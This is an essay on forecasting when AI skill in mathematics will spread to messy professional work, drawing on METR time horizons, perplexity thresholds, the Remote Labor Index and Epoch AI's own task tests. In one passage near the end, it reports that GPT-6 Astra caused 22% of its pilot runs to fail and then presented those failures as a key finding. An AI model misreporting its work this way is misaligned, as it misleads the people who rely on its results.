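Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the poor results of imitation are weak evidence about the models that proved the famous theorems. The better results of reinforcement learning are more relevant, but they come from a model with 14 billion weights trained on contest-style problems. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the experiment on a frontier model by removing its mathematical training and measuring which other abilities it loses.

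### Transfer between six subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared mathematics with five other subjects. They took two older Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and trained a separate copy of each on 3,000 problems from a single subject. The subjects were:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
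- logic puzzles
- "simulation", which means predicting what a program will output without running it
- questions about tables of data

Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when they were trained on problems from another subject. They made meaningful progress at logic, simulation and working with tables only when they were trained on those tasks. The simulation results are surprising, because one would expect a model that has practised writing programs to be better at working out what a program does.

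Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' pretraining data, which contained much more mathematics, code and science than material resembling logic puzzles or program simulation. Reinforcement learning could therefore bring out skills in the first group that were already partly there, but the models had to learn those in the second from the start. On one family of logic puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the same models hadn't solved before reinforcement learning, even with many attempts.

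If this explanation is correct, how much mathematical training improves a model's work in a profession depends on how much of that profession's reasoning people have written down. Medicine and law have enormous written records. A manager's reasons for trusting one supplier over another rarely appear in any text, so mathematical training may have little to bring out. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues tested any work of this kind. Every test in both experiments has an answer key, so the results concern transfer from one verifiable domain to others and are only weak evidence about work where answers are harder to check.

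Cheng and colleagues found that filtering the training problems by difficulty improved results within a subject but harmed transfer to others. The same could happen as developers move from contest problems to research mathematics, in which case training on ever harder mathematics would bring less and less benefit elsewhere. But the study used small models and problems far easier than open conjectures.

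The models trained on all six subjects together beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% on a set of 17 tasks. Developers can evidently produce broad ability by training on many subjects, provided that they have enough checkable problems in each. Such problems were much harder to collect outside mathematics. The researchers' filters kept 54,000 of about 162,000 mathematics problems, or one in three, but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, or fewer than one in sixty. The researchers had to filter the science questions more strictly because their answers are often open-ended, and the small model that graded them made more mistakes than an exact comparison would.

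### What correlated scores can show

Factor analysis is another way to look for a connection between abilities. It takes many models' scores on many tests and estimates how few underlying quantities could reproduce the pattern in them. If the models that do well on one test do well on nearly all of them, a single number for each model, called the common factor, predicts most of its scores. Psychologists use the same method on people's test results to derive a measure of general intelligence. A second factor describes the largest pattern that remains, such as a tendency for some models to be better at mathematics and worse at using a computer than the common factor predicts.

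The best-known single number for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that took different ones. The underlying formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of A, D and s that best reproduce the known scores.

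This formula gives each model a single ability score. The index therefore assumes that mathematical ability and other abilities are one thing, and can't test whether they are. Researchers can only check how badly the formula fits the data. The index also becomes less certain when models score 100%, because the formula then implies infinite ability and the statistician has to substitute a slightly lower score. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of substitute affects the results.

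Even a genuine common factor needn't come from transfer. Suppose that developers release models steadily over three years, and that scores in mathematics and in law each rise by 20 points a year because the companies train on both. Individual models also depart from the trend by a standard deviation of 5 points in each subject, independently, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is no better than average at law. The trend spreads scores evenly over 60 points, which gives a variance of 60²/12 = 300. The departures add 25. The correlation between the two subjects is then

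300 / 325 ≈ 0.92,

and one common factor accounts for about 96% of the variation. Yet in this example learning mathematics does nothing for a model's legal ability. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero.

Real scores depend strongly on how large and recent a model is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, from their release dates and how well their underlying base models predict text. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. If the best mathematical models also lead on other tests, forecasters should therefore take this mostly as evidence that those models are large and new.

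Changes over time are somewhat more informative, because developers began large-scale reinforcement learning at a known point, and some tests resembled that training more than others. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found that all but one accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception, an index based on WeirdML, kept rising at its old rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. If so, the training mainly improved performance on tasks similar to those that developers had trained on, even within programming, where answers are easy to check.

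The acceleration also reached different companies at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when its own large-scale reinforcement learning took effect. This makes training a likelier cause of the acceleration than some general property of large models.

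### Pachocki's perplexity argument

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a case for the general-improvement hypothesis without relying on benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, a simpler process in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text before any reinforcement learning. He proposes tracking AI progress by how well models predict text after pretraining.

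The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. This score is also called the pretraining loss.

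OpenAI measured its models on source code from its own internal software. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated abilities |
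|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful written-out reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | unknown |

According to Pachocki, solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single discussion thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects another set of important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the English wording as "further transformative capabilities". Breakthroughs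 in mathematics already count as one such capability, so the phrase doesn't mean transformative AI.

Pachocki's argument matters for timelines because pretraining does not use a proof checker. The model learns to predict text of every kind, including novels, manuals and court judgments. If getting better at this made the mathematical breakthroughs possible, it should also help with work whose results nobody can check.

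### How soon the next threshold might come

The expected date of the next threshold depends on how quickly log-perplexity falls, and that decline seems to have sped up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity values. The fitted decline was 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

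Going from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range, 0.69, takes a fall of 0.07. At the two rates this takes

0.07 / 0.022 ≈ 3.2 years, or 0.07 / 0.156 ≈ 0.45 years.

Counting from Pachocki's post, the same threshold is about three years away (early 2030) at the old pace and between five and six months away (spring 2027) at the new one.

The new rate is uncertain because it comes from the few models OpenAI has trained since February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a decline four to ten times as fast as before. If the old rate stays at 0.022, the wait would be four to ten months.

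A bigger doubt is whether the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the sudden improvement to OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power almost at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation. There are good reasons to favor it, because it explains both the long flat stretch and the steep fall with a single cause and doesn't require AI systems to have sped up the research.

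If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than either fitted line. Log-perplexity fell by 0.23, from 0.99 to 0.76, in the roughly four years after GPT-3.5, or about 0.058 a year. At that rate, it would reach the next threshold in about 15 months, in early 2028.

### Whether lower perplexity explains the breakthroughs

Much of AI's earlier progress in mathematics took place while the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Chatbots in 2023 struggled with long multiplication, but in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved a version of Erdős problem 728. Better prediction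 of text therefore explains little of that improvement. Training on problems with checkable answers is a more likely cause, which fits the checkability hypothesis.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of how models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change in this method that came with GPT-4o. Dividing the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level even when the model has improved. This could hide some progress between GPT-4 and its successors, but it couldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

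The famous results of 2026 did coincide with lower perplexity, and Pachocki's argument is much more plausible here. But the models had probably also received more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, and OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes effort. A convincing test would vary pretraining and later training separately. For example, OpenAI could give an older base model the newest reinforcement learning and see how many of the same open problems it solved.

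Pachocki also identified the thresholds only after models had passed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Scores on existing tests are much easier to forecast than abilities that no model has yet shown. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula relates a model's training budget to its accuracy on several popular benchmarks, although researchers had considered such predictions unreliable. Pachocki hasn't named an ability that he expects to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so his forecast would be hard to refute.

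How much progress a drop of 0.07 represents also depends on how low the measure can go, which nobody knows. No model can reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the limit for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error, but only 15% if the limit is 0.30.

**The test data is code.** A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, but may not be better at anything else. Toby Ord has raised the related worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. Ivanov's results are reassuring about the choice of data. He measured the open-weight models' perplexity on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements agreed closely, and his results changed little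 depending on which one he used. But open-weight developers may balance code and other text differently from OpenAI.

**Other companies' figures aren't comparable.** Anthropic's models proved a generalised Riemann hypothesis, so it would be useful to know whether they had reached the equivalent of 0.76 by then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But the companies use different test data, and the same model could score 0.76 on one company's text and 0.9 on another's. There is no known equivalent of the 0.76 threshold for Anthropic's models, so Pachocki's pattern is based on only one company's models.

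**Models can improve with little change in perplexity.** Kaplan stresses that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. Techkoll reports that he also said large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' ability, including their ECI, but barely changed the loss.

Ivanov estimated the size of this kind of improvement using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Among models with equally good base models, scores rose with release date by 6.9 ECI points a year. The best open-weight models of the same period improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress in open-weight models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

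Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does apply, even roughly, abilities don't appear at fixed points on Pachocki's scale, because later training could give a model at 0.72 the abilities he expects at 0.69. Developers also depend more on being able to score answers in this later training than in pretraining, so the half of progress that comes from it is more likely to favour mathematics over messy work.

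**Progress on broader measures didn't speed up in early 2026.** If log-perplexity tracked general intelligence closely, a sevenfold acceleration should have shown up in models' results across many tests. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time, according to Techkoll. To explain this, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on 5 December that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, such as in a long chain of reasoning, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while perplexity hardly changes. OpenAI's models have improved through lower perplexity and better token use in different proportions over time.

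This explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits the history of OpenAI's models. They improved mostly through reasoning before 2026 and more through pretraining in 2026, so overall progress could have stayed fairly steady while its source changed. Forecasters should therefore not treat the steep fall in OpenAI's loss as a sevenfold acceleration in AI generally. The mathematical breakthroughs that accompanied it could have come from steady progress that happened to reach the level needed to solve famous open problems in 2026.

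## How fast AI improves in different domains

If the general-improvement hypothesis is right, AI should become good at messy work fairly soon after it becomes good at mathematics. How soon depends on how far behind AI is at other kinds of work and how quickly it is catching up. Percentage scores measure neither well, because 60% on a hard test can be a greater achievement than 90% on an easy one. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

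### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The figure describes how hard the tasks are. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average would.
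2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the time people need, t.

The curve can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. On METR's software tasks β is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

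These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

METR's first measurements, published in March 2025, covered software and research tasks. Horizons on these had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Some benchmarks had only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both h and β. For those, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce the score.

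| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (operating programs and websites as a person does) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured differently, by time between failures | about 20 months |

Mathematics was among the faster-improving domains, with a doubling time of about three months on problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but it wasn't far ahead of science and programming. Computer use was about two years behind and improving at a similar pace. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of that gap. OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

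It also found tasks for which a time horizon makes little sense. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

### Why the growth rate matters more than the gap

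Suppose that AI's horizon in one domain is G times shorter than in a leading domain, and that it doubles every d months. It will reach the leading domain's present horizon after

d × log₂ G months.

A domain 50 times behind needs 5.6 doublings. That takes just under two years if each doubling takes four months, and more than nine years if each takes 20 months.

| Present gap | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
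|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 50 times | 1.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 500 times | 3.0 years | 14.9 years |

AI could be 500 times behind in a domain where it improves quickly and still catch up sooner than in a domain where it is only ten times behind but improves slowly. So a forecaster who knows that AI is much worse at managing a project than at proving theorems knows little about when it will manage projects well.

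The leading domain also keeps improving. If both domains double every four months, the gap stays at 50 times and the lagging domain stays about two years behind. If the lagging domain doubles only every 20 months while the leading one still doubles every four, the gap grows from 50 times to about 260 times within a year. A wide gap fits both hypotheses, but a constant gap fits the general-improvement hypothesis, while a growing gap is what the checkability hypothesis would predict for work that is hard to check.

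The domains where AI improves slowly matter most for transformative AI. METR points out that the date when AI could automate the economy depends on the last skills it acquires. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

All these calculations assume constant growth rates. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, who helped produce the original measurements, explains how much this assumption can matter. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing only how sharply the growth of horizons speeds up can move the arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

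### Horizons in late 2026

The horizon of AI models on software tasks is growing faster than before. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about seven hours by now.

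Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models, but cautioned that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. METR's update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

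METR reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But researchers can't estimate a rate of improvement from results that are all failures. Models that produce no useful designs this year might produce many next year or none for a decade, and today's data would be the same in either case.

**Inside the AI companies.** AI developers' own records have started to provide better evidence about growth on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents. According to Udinmwen's summary of the main results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap is a delay of only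 one year.

The gap between benchmark results and companies' internal work is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated how the models used at OpenAI and Google would perform on METR's tests, based on their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. At 80% success, the estimated benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons grow at the same rate in both settings, internal work would lag the benchmark by just over a year and a half.

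Naam argues that the growth rates differ. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. This is the most direct evidence so far that progress on messy work is slower, and it would favour the checkability hypothesis if the gap continued. But it covers only four months and compares measured results with benchmark horizons that Naam had to infer. Staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if ability were rising quickly.

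Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length can also greatly lower an 80% horizon. If a quarter of requests are too unclear for anyone to complete, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. Naam's figures imply that its agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, less than a tenth of their apparent 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Evidently, a task's being short does less to ensure success in real work than it does on METR's tasks.

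Checkability doesn't explain all the variation either, because the complexity of a job also seems to matter. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), even though code is usually among the easiest work to test.

### How accurate the estimates are

Estimates of individual models' horizons are very uncertain. Kwa's note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The uncertainty grew as models began to complete nearly all of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons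 above 16 hours, and it added longer tasks in the November update partly for this reason.

Many of the human times are estimates too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Paying several experts to spend days on the same task is expensive, and some tasks are too hard for anyone who tries them.

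Errors in these times affect the long-run growth rate less than the recent one. The tasks in the original study differed in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest ones by a factor of two, that would account for only one of the 13. The recent trend covers fewer doublings and depends on the longest tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the true figure at the end were 13.5 hours, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

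A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong reached a similar conclusion by simulation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of failed human attempts and of the uncertainty in estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
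- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true growth rate would be higher than the published one.

METR's curve is based on the assumption that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big an improvement as going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a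 flexible curve. Their curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, so a model that got slightly better could move quickly from one end of the range to the other. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line.

The new curve predicted success better than METR's on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fitting. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points nearly matched METR's after a simple rescaling.

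The finding is more of a problem for comparisons between domains, because the flat and steep stretches could lie anywhere on the scale in another field. In the 2025 comparison, AI's time horizon was about one or two minutes for computer use and over an hour for programming. Even if both horizons had the same doubling time, nobody knows whether AI was gaining ability at the same speed in both. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the pattern should continue for tasks longer than those METR has now. They cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI succeeded, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that is typical of paid work, a growing horizon in software can't simply be converted into a date when AI will be able to do other jobs.

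### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly every domain in METR's comparison was easy to score and therefore easy to train on, so METR expects the benchmarks to be easier than real work. It also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Similar growth across these domains could just mean that companies were training on all of them.

The extrapolation can look absurd in a well-chosen domain such as chess. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) relays a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that speculatively converts chess ratings into human time. By this calculation, computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days in chess.

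METR tried to measure how its own tasks differ from ordinary work. It listed 16 features that make real tasks harder for AI, such as a changing environment or scoring that isn't purely automatic, and gave each task a messiness score equal to the number of these features it had. AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In the original paper, METR also found that performance rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, as the general-improvement hypothesis predicts. But METR acknowledges that all its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, so this comparison is between fairly clean tasks and very clean ones.

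AI performance on the same task can differ depending on how it is scored. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole product instead of relying on an automatic test. Code that passes its tests can still lack the documentation or structure that a project needs before anyone can use it.

METR's tasks also resemble mathematical problems in being self-contained. They are designed to include everything a newly hired contractor would need. Ho thinks missing context is a major reason AI hasn't taken over even short, apparently easy jobs such as answering email.

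In 2025, a commenter on Ho's essay expected AI to improve more slowly on tests closer to economic value. Kwa disagreed, predicting that such tests would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. METR's comparison supports Kwa on computer use, where AI was far behind but improved about as fast as it did in programming. Self-driving and Naam's four months of company data support the commenter. If Kwa is right about most work, success in mathematics means that similar success elsewhere is perhaps a few years away, but if the commenter is right, it could take decades.

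Neither prediction is easy to test on the longest projects. People usually collaborate on work that takes months, and when Kwa wrote the January note, METR had no tasks in which an AI agent worked back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can run a three-year project alone, or that it can run one with a manager's regular advice. Kwa thinks METR's tasks can't determine which.

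## How AI performs on open-ended professional work

METR designs its tasks for testing, and software scores most of them. Other researchers have based their tests on work that clients or employers needed, and have had people judge the results. These tests bear more directly on transformative AI than a proof does, because people already pay for the work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can do a freelancer's job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built it from 240 projects, most of them past work bought from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished result. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its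 emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Other projects include video games, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

The agent works alone from the brief and the files. Three people then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

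Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement because detailed rubrics had often failed in their early trials. A design could meet every listed criterion and still fall short of professional standards, and developers who train models with rubrics risk rewarding such designs. A design can also look good but get a basic requirement wrong. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Sehwag, one of the researchers, gave the example of a window design that nobody will pay for if the dimensions are wrong.

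In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. At the professionals' prices, Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes the client had ordered, and in another project a house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

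Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the product or using it. This fits the checkability hypothesis, as does the fact that AI models had solved five of the six Olympiad problems three months earlier.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) changed little for a while, and HCAMag reported that the best as of mid-2026 was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then beat every earlier one, according to the Center for AI Safety. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 produced passing work on 41.3% of the projects at its high-effort setting. The three other models with RLI scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

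The models were improving even though their scores were close to zero. Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare two agents' results for the same project and choose the one closer to acceptable. They turned these choices into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen. The professionals' rating was fixed at 1,000. The agents of October 2025 had ratings between 411 and 509, and newer models generally rated higher than older ones. Unlike a success rate, these ratings can measure progress on tasks that every model still fails.

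Part of the rise may come from better testing. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* suggests that the first evaluations probably didn't draw out the models' full abilities. But the top score was still below 5% after the testers improved their methods, so better testing can explain only a small part of the increase.

The graders' reliability matters more now than it did in 2025. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the first evaluation, but two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time, because each would reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that agreement will fall as the agents' results become more complex.

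The projects are also less messy than much professional work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. They also excluded search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and made sure every brief contained enough information to finish the job. The RLI therefore tests AI on work that software can't grade, but only where the goal is fairly clear and a person can judge the result within minutes.

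AI's scores on professional work depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the RLI, but the best models were already approaching experts on GDPval, an earlier test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI that uses professional tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that GDPval turned out to be a poor guide to when AI will take over jobs, even though hundreds of experts had worked to make its tasks realistic. A very high RLI score might be an equally poor guide. Epoch AI expects that professionals would then delegate more to AI, as programmers do now, but that whole professions would not be automated.

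### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, whose standards it knows well. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would have, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

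Epoch AI's staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

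Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and again none met the standard for employees on any task, according to Hong's (2026) article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The complete lack of successes is partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers remove tasks once AI can do them, models will always fail most of the remaining tasks.

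The faults were mostly failures of judgement. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many good examples to copy when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it included so much information that the graphic communicated little. In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

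The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is hard to use their judgement in place of a proof assistant when choosing among many attempts.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but they differed by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work. This may be because a single score can hide different strengths. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Extra skill in mathematics raises a model's overall score, whether or not it helps with anything else.

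Chance may also have contributed, since the test had only 11 tasks with one attempt each. The order is reversed on GDPx, another test of professional work, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. The leading models seem to be good at different professional tasks, and neither is clearly better at professional work in general.

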